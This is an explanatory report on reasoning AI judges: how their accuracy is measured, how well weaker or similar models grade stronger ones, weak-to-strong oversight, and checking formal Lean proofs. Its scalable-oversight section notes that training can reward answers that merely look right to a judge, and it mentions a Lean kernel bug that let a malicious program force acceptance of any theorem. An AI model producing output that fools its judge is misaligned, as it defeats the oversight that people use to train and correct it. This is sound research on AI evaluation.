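# AI judges that reason: how well they grade answers from stronger or similar models

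## What a reasoning judge does and how its accuracy is measured

In AI research, a judge is a language model that evaluates the output of another language model, or sometimes its own. It may decide whether an answer is correct, or which of two answers is better. The model that wrote the answer is the candidate model, also called the generator, solver, policy or proposer. Developers use judges because human graders are slow and expensive, while a judge can grade a very large set of answers and explain each verdict in writing.

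Many judges today reason before they decide. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field for policymakers, describes reasoning systems as ones that produce explicit intermediate steps, called a chain of thought or, when written out, a trace, before answering. Its example is a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it drowns. A model without reasoning immediately answers "sugar cube" and then interprets the clues to fit that answer. A reasoning model works through the clues, considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and prefers the coffee beans.

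Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to rewarded answers. In mathematics and programming, a simple program can assign the reward by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running tests on the code. DeepSeek trained its R1 model this way, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that self-checking and reflection seemed to emerge during training without being taught directly. A reasoning model therefore does some checking even when it is solving a problem rather than judging an answer.

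A reasoning judge is a model that writes a chain of thought before grading an answer. Its prompt contains the problem, the candidate model's answer and an instruction. In its chain of thought, the judge may solve the problem from scratch, check the answer line by line, or substitute the result back into the question. It then writes a verdict in a fixed format that a program can read. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls this a generative verifier, as opposed to older reward models that output only a number. The term "reasoning judge" covers both ordinary models told to think step by step and models specially trained for long reasoning, and findings about one kind may not apply to the other.

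### What judges are for

One use of AI judges is to rank models. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares commercial models, describes a test of office work in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A judge drawn from a panel of three compares two models' submissions for the same task without knowing which model produced which. The firm then converts the judges' preferences into ratings like those used in chess.

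Judges also choose among sampled answers. A language model usually gives different answers when run several times on one problem, so a developer can improve accuracy by sampling many and keeping the one a judge picks as best. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), the judge reads a prompt listing between two and sixteen solutions and outputs the number of the best one. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) applies the idea to written proofs, which have no final number to check, and combines tournaments between proofs with ordinary judging. A simpler method, rejection sampling, draws answers until the judge accepts one.

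Judges have the most consequential use in training, where they supply the reward for work such as essays, which no program can score the way it scores a sum. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the judge gives each output a whole-number quality score from 0 to 9, and the candidate model is trained to get higher scores. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that judges its own answers on tasks that are hard to verify, and whose training improves both its judging and its answers. A mistaken verdict does more damage in training than in a ranking, because the candidate model can learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly rewards.

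### One answer or two, with or without a key

The two common formats are pointwise and pairwise judging. In pointwise judging, the judge sees one answer and accepts it, rejects it, or scores it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a sample prompt for a step-by-step analysis followed by an integer score from 1 to 10. In pairwise judging, the judge sees two answers and picks one. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) formally defines this as a function that takes an instruction and two responses and returns one of the responses.

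A judge that must pick the better of two answers will pick one even when both are wrong, so a pairwise verdict alone doesn't establish that either answer is correct. Pairwise judging can also require many more verdicts during training. Grading eight answers to one question pointwise takes eight verdicts, but comparing every pair takes 28.

Judging setups also differ in whether the judge sees a reference answer. Artificial Analysis shows its judge the true answer when it grades a test of 3,000 factual questions, and the judge only labels each response as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. This is mostly a matching task, so a modest model can often do it for questions it could never have answered. In reference-free judging, the judge has only the problem, the response and its own abilities, so answers from a stronger or very similar model could be hard to grade accurately.

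### Two kinds of error

A judge that accepts or rejects answers can go wrong by rejecting a correct answer or by accepting a wrong one. Suppose a candidate model gives 100 answers, of which 90 are correct, and a lenient judge accepts nearly everything:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Wrong answers | 9 | 1 | 10 |

The judge's verdicts are correct for 91 of the 100 answers, but it caught only one of the ten wrong answers. Its accuracy is high mainly because the candidate model answered 90 questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer without reading it would have scored 90%.

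Two rates, one for each row of the table, show this. Acceptance of correct answers, or the true positive rate, is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, here 90 of 90, or 100%. The error detection rate, or true negative rate, is the share of wrong answers that it rejects, here 1 of 10, or 10%. The false acceptance rate is one minus the error detection rate, or 90% for this judge. Balanced accuracy is the average of acceptance of correct answers and error detection, or 55%. A judge that flipped a coin or accepted everything would score 50%.

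Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. In the "accepts" column, that is 90 of 99, or 90.9%. Precision matters to anyone who plans to use the accepted answers, but it too depends heavily on how good the candidate model is.

A stricter judge that accepts 81 of the 90 correct answers and rejects 8 of the 10 wrong ones has a plain accuracy of 89%. This is lower than the lenient judge's accuracy, even though the stricter judge is much better. The table below gives both judges' scores for this candidate model and then for a weaker one with 50 correct answers in 100, assuming each judge accepts correct answers and rejects wrong ones at the same rates for both models. The last row, verifier gain, is precision minus the candidate model's own accuracy.

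| | Lenient, 90 correct | Stricter, 90 correct | Lenient, 50 correct | Stricter, 50 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | 91% | 89% | 55% | 85% |
| Balanced accuracy | 55% | 85% | 55% | 85% |
| Precision | 90.9% | 97.6% | 52.6% | 81.8% |
| Verifier gain (points) | 0.9 | 7.6 | 2.6 | 31.8 |

Only balanced accuracy stays the same when the mix of right and wrong answers changes. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend it for choosing judges for this reason and derive its connection to ranking. Let $a$ be the share of correct answers the judge accepts, $f$ the false acceptance rate and $p$ the true share of correct answers. The judge then accepts a share $ap + f(1-p)$ of all answers. The difference between two candidate models' acceptance rates is therefore the difference in their true accuracy times $(a - f)$. The factor $a - f$, called Youden's J,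 equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. It is 0.1 for the lenient judge, so a ten-point lead in true accuracy becomes a one-point lead in acceptance rate. For the stricter judge it is 0.7, so the same lead becomes seven points.

The problem hardly arises in pairwise judging. Each pair contains one better and one worse answer, so guessing gets half of them right, and plain accuracy is a good enough measure.

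This arithmetic treats $a$ and $f$ as fixed properties of the judge, though they can vary with the candidate model. Balanced accuracy does not change just because a candidate makes fewer mistakes, but it can change when the mistakes are harder to spot or when the judge tends to make the same ones.

### What the judge adds

Verifier gain, the term of Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, puts a number on what the filtering is worth. Precision in the same notation is the number of accepted correct answers over the number of all accepted answers:

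$$\text{precision} = \frac{ap}{ap + f(1-p)}$$

Subtracting $p$, the candidate model's accuracy before judging, and tidying up gives

$$\text{verifier gain} = \frac{p(1-p)(a-f)}{ap + f(1-p)}$$

A judge adds nothing if it accepts right and wrong answers equally often ($a = f$), however high its plain accuracy, and it is worse than no judge if it accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. The gain can never exceed $1-p$. A perfect judge adds ten points to a model that is right 90% of the time and fifty points to one that is right half the time, so a small gain with a strong candidate model is not by itself evidence of a poor judge.

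Precision also doesn't reflect how many answers the judge rejects. A judge that accepts one answer in a hundred, and is right about that one, has perfect precision, but a developer would have to sample about a hundred answers for each one kept. Zhou and colleagues calculate precision slightly differently. For each problem, they find the share of accepted answers that are correct, then average these shares over all problems. If the judge rejects every answer to a problem, they use the candidate model's unfiltered accuracy instead. Their result can differ from the precision calculated by pooling all the answers, because pooling gives more weight to problems on which the judge accepts many answers.

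### Stronger, similar and weaker judges

The judge may be more capable than the candidate model, about as capable, or less capable. A more capable judge raises the fewest concerns, and much current practice aims for one by using a leading commercial model to grade smaller ones. The judge and candidate are similar when a model grades its own work or that of another model in its family, meaning models from the same developer and line that share much of their data and training method. Similarity differs from equal ability, because two models can have identical scores but fail on different questions, while a large model and a small one from the same family can have very different scores but fail in the same way.

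Less capable judges are already in use, partly to keep scores comparable over time. For this reason, Artificial Analysis keeps each item on one of its checklists with the same judge, and the judging panel (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) is older than the newest models it grades.

The larger reason to study weaker judges is that people may end up in the same position. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code. Its human supervisors could not reliably tell whether the code was safe to run or did what they had asked. Supervision that keeps working past that point is called scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) says it could include labels, reward signals and critiques. Weak-to-strong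 oversight is the version in which a less capable model or person evaluates or trains a more capable model. The weaker party's verdicts can still steer the stronger model if they carry enough information, but otherwise training may reward answers that merely look right.

Researchers can't directly test a judge's accuracy on answers that no human can check, so they use problems with known answers and hide those answers from the judge. The candidate model answers each problem, the judge grades its answers, and a program marks the same answers against the key. Zhou and colleagues draw 64 answers per problem from each candidate model and give the judge eight of them, four right and four wrong when there are enough of each. They also have each judge solve the same problems alone, and use its solving accuracy to measure the capability gap, which is the difference in ability between the candidate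 model and the judge. Other studies measure the gap by model size or by the computing power used in training, and these measures may not agree.

Studies also differ in what the judge lacks. In some oversight experiments, the judge is missing information, such as a long text it has no time to read. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) shows the judge the whole problem and the proposed answer, so the judge lacks ability rather than information. This is closer to the worry that a judge could inspect all of a piece of code and still find it too hard to follow.

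Bowman and colleagues use a design called sandwiching, which picks tasks where the model does better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts must get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts score the result only at the end. In their own experiment, known answers replace the experts. Burns and colleagues also measure results against known answers, but concede that truly superhuman tasks would have none.

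Marking by the final answer has drawbacks. It counts a lucky guess, or a right answer reached through a flawed argument, as correct, so a judge that objects to the argument loses a point. Nearly all problems with a reliable answer key are also ones that a person has already solved. Open-ended writing has no answer key, so Liu and colleagues use a more capable model as the "gold-standard" judge and measure agreement with that model rather than truth.

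Researchers hold three main views about what limits a judge. The first is that a judge is limited by its own ability, so it cannot reliably grade an answer to a problem it could not have solved. The second is that checking is easier than solving, much as multiplying two primes is easier than recovering them from their product, so a judge can be useful well beyond the problems it can solve. The third is that independence matters most, because even a very capable judge will accept mistakes it would have made itself.

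## The view that a judge cannot grade what it cannot solve

The simplest way to grade an answer without a reference answer is to solve the problem and compare results. If a judge that works this way gets a problem wrong, it rejects every correct answer and accepts only the wrong answers that match its own, so its balanced accuracy on that problem is at most 50%.

A reasoning judge can also check an answer line by line, but checking a line often takes the same knowledge as writing it. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) includes an accounting question about a two-year telephone lease that starts in April 2023. The customer pays $3,000 at the start and $9,000 at the end of each of the two years, and the question asks how the lease affects the 2023 accounts. The correct answer spreads the $21,000 total evenly over the two years, which gives an expense of $7,875 for the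 nine months to December. An answer that charged only the $3,000 paid in 2023 would contain no arithmetic error, so a judge that didn't know the accounting rule could reread it many times without finding the mistake.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, analyze how a judge that grades answers by comparing them with its own ranks models that are more accurate than it is. Suppose every question has two possible answers, the judge gets 80% of them right, and each candidate model is right wherever the judge is right. The judge agrees with a candidate on the 80% that both get right and on every question that both get wrong. A candidate with a true accuracy of 85% therefore scores 95%, one with 90% scores 90%, and one with 95% scores 85%. The ranking is reversed because every question that a candidate gets right and the judge gets wrong counts against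 the candidate.

The effect is weaker when questions have more than two possible answers, since two models can then give different wrong answers. Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's answers to grade ten leading models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The resulting ranking was badly out of order but not fully reversed.

### Judging questions the judge gets wrong

In October 2024, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues built the benchmark *JudgeBench* on the premise that a model which can't solve a problem consistently will also struggle to tell its correct answers from its wrong ones. They took hard problems with known answers, sampled several responses to each from GPT-4o, and kept the problems it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. This gave them 350 pairs of one correct and one wrong response, covering general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Because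 the same model wrote both responses, a judge can't pick the correct one by its style.

The judge sees each pair twice, in both orders, and gets no credit if it switches its pick. A judge that guessed at random each time would average 50% if it kept its first pick for the second order, and 25% if it guessed again. Tan and colleagues found that many strong models of the time, including GPT-4o, did only slightly better than guessing. The survey *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that reward models scored between 59% and 64%, and that fine-tuning improved a small Llama model's score by 14%. General ability therefore does not fully determine how well a model judges.

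The low scores fit the view that a judge's own ability limits how well it can grade, but GPT-4o was grading its own mistakes. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may make the benchmark especially hard for the model that wrote the responses. GPT-4o may have failed because it repeated its errors when judging, which would support the third view, that independence matters most. GPT-4o could also solve the problems some of the time, so the benchmark doesn't show how well it would judge answers far beyond its ability. The scores are also for 2024 models, not current ones.

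Krumdick and colleagues tested the view more directly by recording whether each judge could answer each question itself. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older chatbot benchmark. They first corrected 15 of the 40 reference answers, which GPT-4 had written, because they were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning. Six models answered all 200 questions, and each of the 1,200 answers received three human grades. The researchers dropped the 14% of answers without a clear verdict from the graders.

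Five of the six models then acted as judges. They could reason before each attempt, and the majority verdict from five attempts counted. The table shows how well they agreed with the human graders when judging pairs of answers in which exactly one was correct. The measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

| Judge | No reference, judge had answered correctly | No reference, judge had answered wrongly | Human reference, judge had answered correctly | Human reference, judge had answered wrongly |
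|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.56 |

Without a reference answer, every judge agreed less with the graders on questions it had answered wrongly, and Phi 4 did no better than chance. A human-written reference removed most of this difference. When GPT-4o used its own answer as the reference instead, its agreement rose to 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and fell to 0.16 on the others.

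The same judges graded the same answers well once they had a human reference, so the missing solution must explain most of the gap. Without that result, difficulty alone could have explained it, since answers to questions that a judge gets wrong may be harder for anyone to grade. A model's solution also helped. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges' average pointwise agreement was 0.46 with no reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's answer and 0.69 with the human one.

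However, these results don't support a strict cap, because four of the five judges stayed above chance on questions they had answered wrongly. Some of that success may come from easy pairs, since the two answers came from different models and one could be plainly worse. In pointwise judging without a reference, agreement on these questions was between 0.03 and 0.18. The split between questions a judge can and cannot solve is also rough, because it rests on one attempt per question and a lucky guess could put a question in the wrong group.

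### Giving the judge a reference

If weak judges grade poorly mainly because they lack the solution, a reference answer should help them more than it helps strong judges. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, found this pattern with 11 judges on five sets of answer pairs that people had compared. GPT-4o, which was more capable than any of the judges, wrote the references. Average accuracy rose from 72.3% with a basic prompt to 79.1% with a reference and detailed instructions. Llama 3 8B rose from 60.1% to 77.5%, while Llama 3.1 70B rose only from 85.2% to 85.9%.

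Better instructions produced much of this gain. A more detailed prompt with no reference had already brought Llama 3 8B to 72.3%, so the reference accounts for only about five of its 17 points. A better reference helped little until the prompt explained how to use it. Under an older prompt with little such guidance, the judges averaged 73.3% with references they had written themselves and 74.0% with GPT-4o's. The human comparisons also reflect a preference for answers that follow instructions and are brief, so this study is weaker evidence about correctness than that of Krumdick and colleagues.

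A reference helps only if the judge follows it. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 judges to grade answers to factual questions against a deliberately false reference, so an answer that matched it counted as correct. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the true reference was replaced with an unrelated answer of the same type, such as one name for another. GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, and Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 96.0% to 36.2%. The largest drops came from judges rejecting answers that matched the false reference.

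Models trained for long reasoning did much better. GPT-5 lost only 2.3 points on the same test, and the reasoning version of Qwen3 30B lost 13.8, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version. However, prompting GPT-4o to reason step by step increased its loss on these questions from 48.7 to 66.2 points, although it reduced the loss when the false reference was plausible. Losses were generally larger for facts that never change than for fast-changing ones, which suggests that judges override a reference mainly where their own knowledge is strong.

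When a weaker model judges a stronger one, the more relevant case is a true reference that contradicts the judge's own wrong answer. Lee and colleagues tested something close to this. On questions where a judge's answer differed from the original reference, they had it grade once against that reference and once against its own answer. Accuracy was nearly the same both times. Lee and colleagues conclude that judges grade reliably when the reference matches their beliefs, but the result also means that the judges followed the original reference about as well when it contradicted them. Krumdick and colleagues similarly found that human references helped judges grade more accurately on questions they had answered wrongly. Judges probably have little confidence in many of their wrong answers, and so give them up more easily than well-known facts.

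### A limit on correcting the judge's errors

Writing a reference answer for every question takes a lot of work. An easier approach is to have the judge grade every answer, have people label a small random sample, and use those labels to correct the judge's overall bias. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the candidate model, no such correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

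As before, let $p$ be the candidate model's accuracy, $a$ the share of correct answers the judge accepts, and $f$ the share of wrong answers it accepts. The judge accepts a share $m = ap + f(1-p)$ of all answers, which generally differs from $p$. The developer uses the labeled sample to measure the difference between the judge's acceptance rate and the true accuracy, then subtracts that difference from the acceptance rate on the full set. The best version of the method also gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less informative, so the resulting estimate is never less precise than one based on the labels alone.

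How much the verdicts help depends on $\rho$, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth:

$$\rho^2 = \frac{p(1-p)(a-f)^2}{m(1-m)}$$

With unlimited verdicts from the judge, $n$ labels give the same precision as $n/(1-\rho^2)$ labels would without a judge. Dorner and colleagues use the Cramér–Rao bound, a limit on the precision of unbiased estimates, to show that no unbiased method can do better. They also show that $\rho^2$ is at most one half when the judge's plain accuracy is at least 50% but no higher than $p$, so the multiplier $1/(1-\rho^2)$ is at most two.

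The proof assumes that each answer is either right or wrong and that the judge either accepts or rejects it. It also assumes that the developer chooses the answers to label at random, wants an unbiased estimate, and doesn't know the judge's error rates for this candidate model in advance.

To see where the one half comes from, fix the candidate's accuracy and the judge's plain accuracy. This fixes how many mistakes the judge makes, but not how they divide between wrong answers accepted and correct answers rejected. Dorner and colleagues use calculus to show that $\rho^2$ is largest at one of two extremes. If the judge accepts every wrong answer, $\rho^2$ can't exceed 1/9. If it rejects every wrong answer, then $f = 0$ and the formula becomes

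$$\rho^2 = \frac{a(1-p)}{1-ap}$$

The denominator is the share of all answers that the judge rejects. It includes all the wrong answers, which make up a share of $1-p$. A judge no more accurate than the candidate must also make mistakes on a share of at least $1-p$, and here every mistake is a rejected correct answer. The denominator is therefore at least $2(1-p)$, so $\rho^2$ is at most $a/2$, which is at most one half.

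Suppose a candidate model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and a judge grades them with a plain accuracy of 90%. The judge makes 100 mistakes, and its usefulness depends on how many are wrong answers it accepted and how many are right answers it rejected. The last column gives the number of labels that, combined with unlimited judge verdicts, would be as precise as 1,000 labels alone.

| The judge's 100 mistakes | Error detection rate | Precision | Labels needed |
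|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects 100 correct answers | 100% | 100% | 556 |
| Rejects 90 correct answers, accepts 10 wrong ones | 90% | 98.8% | 610 |
| Rejects 50 correct answers, accepts 50 wrong ones | 50% | 94.4% | 802 |
| Accepts 100 wrong answers | 0% | 90% | 1,000 |

Savings in practice were often smaller than the limit. In Dorner and colleagues' main tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, the best possible multiplier stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was below two even when GPT-4 judged the weaker Llama 3 70B. A more accurate judge raises the theoretical limit. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the candidate model, the limit is four instead of two.

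The theorem would also not apply if the judge's error rates were known in advance. A developer who knew $a$ and $f$ could calculate the candidate's accuracy as $(m-f)/(a-f)$ with no new labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) takes a step in this direction by building the two rates into its estimate. But the rates can change from one candidate model to the next, and developers have the least evidence about them for a new, stronger model.

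### Measuring a model and catching its mistakes

The main reply to the theorem is that it concerns estimating a model's overall accuracy, not catching individual errors. In the example above, the judge that rejects 100 correct answers also rejects every wrong one, so every answer it accepts is correct. It is an excellent filter, but using it to estimate accuracy saves less than half of the labels. The stricter judge from the previous section is also a good filter, but with its help 1,000 labels would be only as informative as about 1,450 labels without it.

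Measurement often has to separate models that are only a point or two apart, and 100 mistakes in 1,000 answers are enough to hide such a difference. But a filter is useful as long as the judge accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. The theorem is therefore a serious problem for anyone using an older model to rank newer ones, but it doesn't rule out a weaker judge that finds most of a stronger model's errors.

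The theorem compares the accuracy of the judge's verdicts with the accuracy of the candidate's answers, and also places no condition on the judge's ability to solve the problems. Dorner and colleagues say that larger savings are possible when judging an answer is substantially easier than producing one. Their MMLU experiments could not test this, because the judge graded by answering each question itself, which made judging as hard as solving.

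The best evidence that a judge's ability limits its individual verdicts is therefore the experiment by Krumdick and colleagues, not the theorem. Its judges were models from 2024 or earlier, and none had the training for long reasoning that protected GPT-5 from false references. Many of its questions depended on accounting rules and financial formulas. A judge can check a proposed solution to an equation it couldn't have solved by substituting it back in, but it has no easy way to check an answer about a lease if it doesn't know the rule.

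## The view that checking is easier than solving

For many problems, finding an answer takes a long search, but checking one takes only a short routine, such as substituting a proposed solution back into an equation. For these problems, a judge needs only enough ability to carry out the routine, however capable the model that found the answer. This asymmetry argument is the main reason to expect that weaker judges could keep up with stronger models.

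One example is writing 8,051 as the product of two whole numbers greater than one. The simplest method is to try dividing by each prime in turn, which succeeds on the 23rd attempt, at 83. Someone who already has the answer, 83 × 97, needs a single multiplication to confirm it. Adding two digits to the number can require up to ten times as many trial divisions, but it makes the multiplication only slightly longer.

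Solving a hard Sudoku can mean guessing a digit, following the consequences and starting again if the guess was wrong. A person who has never solved a Sudoku can check a filled grid by confirming that each row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9 once, and that the printed clues are unchanged.

An essay is harder to check than a factoring or a Sudoku solution. One exact test shows whether a factoring is right, and a Sudoku grid is correct if it meets every condition on a complete list. Nobody can write such a test or list for an essay on the causes of a war. Every sentence could be true while the essay leaves out the most important cause, and only a reader who already knows about that cause will notice.

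Even for a puzzle, how easy an answer is to check depends on what it claims. If the answer is that a Sudoku has no solution, the judge has no completed grid to inspect and may have to repeat the search.

Mathematical proofs written in ordinary prose are harder to check than a completed Sudoku but easier to check than an essay. Each step should follow from earlier ones, so a judge can check them one at a time. But such proofs skip details, and the judge has to decide whether each jump is justified.

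### Grading olympiad proofs step by step

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on proofs of this kind. The researchers collected 80 recent problems from ten mathematics competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, three leading models of the time, wrote solutions divided into steps, without web search or code. The researchers discarded badly formatted solutions, which left 200 with 1,860 steps in total. These were finished proofs, not the much longer traces that the models produce while working.

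The researchers employed 52 people to grade the steps, 35 of them with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. Graders had the official solutions and spent an average of 90 minutes on each proof. Three rounds of review followed. A step counted as wrong if it was false, wasn't sufficiently justified or relied on an earlier wrong step. By this standard, 1,080 steps (58%) were correct. Only 42 of the 200 solutions were correct throughout, and four of these came from Claude Sonnet 4, which made 72 attempts.

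The judges received the problem and the proof but not the official solution. The table shows how some of the 29 judges did on individual steps.

| Judge | Type | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps detected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | 94.4% | 78.7% | 86.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 88.2% | 78.6% | 83.4% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Open | 94.5% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| gpt-oss-20B | Open | 93.1% | 57.3% | 75.2% |
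| Qwen3 235B | Open | 97.4% | 47.7% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Closed | 97.5% | 43.7% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open | 90.3% | 47.6% | 68.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | Closed | 98.2% | 14.1% | 56.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open | 98.4% | 10.1% | 54.3% |

The best closed models outperformed every open model, meaning one that anyone can download. Among the open models, OpenAI's two gpt-oss models did best. Specialized models that score each step numerically did worse than most reasoning judges, with a balanced accuracy of at most 64.2%.

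All the judges in the table accepted most of the correct steps, so they differed mainly in how many errors they caught. The weakest accepted nearly everything. When asked to name the first wrong step in each proof, Llama 3.3 70B succeeded for only two of the 158 flawed proofs. Pandit and colleagues observe that the ranking of judges roughly follows their ability to solve hard problems, and suggest that judging may require some minimum ability to solve them. This supports the view that a judge is limited by what it can solve.

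The researchers also looked at errors that one open judge, ByteDance's Seed-OSS 36B, had missed. It accepted two steps that left something out, as the essay did with the missing cause. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only a single input. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4 divided a problem into cases and omitted one.

### From self-checking to checking a stronger model

The three models that wrote the proofs also judged their own work. For each proof, Pandit and colleagues compared the share of steps the model had got right with the share it later graded correctly. The share graded correctly was higher on all but a few problems. The researchers take this as a hopeful sign that judges may not need to be as powerful as the models they grade.

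However, this comparison sets a low bar, because a judge that accepts every step has an accuracy equal to the share of steps that are correct. A judge scores higher if it catches more wrong steps than it rejects correct ones. On the whole benchmark, Llama 3.3 70B caught about 79 of the 780 wrong steps and rejected about 17 of the 1,080 correct ones. It therefore graded 61.4% of steps correctly, above the 58.1% that were correct, even though it missed about nine in ten errors.

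The strict grading rule may also help judges. Every step that relies on a mistake counts as wrong, so finding one mistake can be enough to mark several later steps wrong.

Self-checking also provides little evidence about how well weaker models judge stronger ones, because the judge and the candidate are the same model. It can show that judging is easier than solving for that model, but not how large a capability gap that advantage could offset.

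Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts on the other models' proofs are a better test. It wrote a fully correct proof only about 6% of the time, but across all three models' proofs, it accepted 41 of the 42 correct ones and rejected 93 of the 158 flawed ones. Sonnet 4 wrote 68 of the flawed proofs, and its mistakes were the easiest for all three judges to catch. Even if it rejected all 68, it must also have rejected at least 25 of the 90 flawed proofs by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also accepted at least 37 of their 38 correct proofs.

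Claude Sonnet 4 could therefore tell good proofs from bad ones to some extent, even when much better solvers had written them. But it may have caught little more than a quarter of the flawed ones. Pandit and colleagues, who looked at individual steps, describe it as unable to identify stronger models' errors. The small gpt-oss-20B did better across all 200 proofs, accepting 90% of the correct ones and rejecting 77% of the flawed ones. The study doesn't report how many of the problems this model could solve, so the size of the capability gap between it and the solvers is unknown.

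### Checking a proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Checking is easiest relative to solving when the candidate model must write out every step, leaving nothing to the judge's discretion. In mathematics, this is called a formal proof. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines it as a proof that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. Its chief architect, de Moura (2026), explains in *The State of Lean* that users have to trust only a small core program, the kernel, and can export proofs for other programs to check.

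Formal proofs used to take a lot of work. A proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and came to about 500,000 lines. According to Hales, Anthropic's 2026 project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem generated 13 million lines in 11 days.

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. The proof was produced with Anthropic's model Claude and consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

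According to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the exported proof was a file of about 62 gigabytes. One independent checker, con-leche, accepted all of its 1.47 million declarations in three minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. Another, nanoda, took about 28 minutes on 80 threads. These programs apply fixed rules and cannot discover a proof, yet they could grade an answer to a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 160 years. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out that they did so before anyone had understood the proof.

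A small checker can still contain mistakes. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) describes a bug, fixed in July 2026, that let a malicious program make the kernel accept any theorem. This is one reason to use several checkers written by different people. Two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, con-leche and con-ron, also come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof if standard set theory is sound.

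### What the formal statement means

These programs confirm that a proof establishes a particular formal statement, but people have to decide whether the statement means what they intended. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in his Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when $n$ is at least 3. An obvious way to write this in Lean uses the natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. The resulting statement is false, because $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$.

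This slip would do little harm, since a false statement has no valid proof and the checker would reject any attempt. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because its proof would pass. Readers can make a similar mistake by assuming that a file proves more than it does. In October 2026, OpenAI released 290 mathematics papers with accompanying Lean code. Buzzard reports that in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is a corollary from the paper.

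Checking the statement can also take a lot of work. Buzzard describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture that relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions outside Mathlib, Lean's main library of expert-checked mathematics.

The Riemann hypothesis was a favorable case because its statement was already in Mathlib, added by the project that *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* describes. It takes only a few lines to state that every zero of the zeta function, apart from the known ones at negative even integers, has real part ½. Experts had vetted those lines, and Alpöge could not have adjusted them to suit the proof. Two separate tools confirmed that the new library's theorem matched the Mathlib statement exactly. People therefore had to understand only a short statement and its definitions instead of 17 million lines of argument.

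### Extracting facts for a logic solver

Everyday tasks are rarely stated formally, but some of their requirements are exact. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that checks whether agents, models that carry out tasks with tools, meet such requirements. A language model breaks the user's request into small factual questions and answers them from the record of what the agent did. The system then turns the requirements into formal rules, and a logic solver tests the facts against them.

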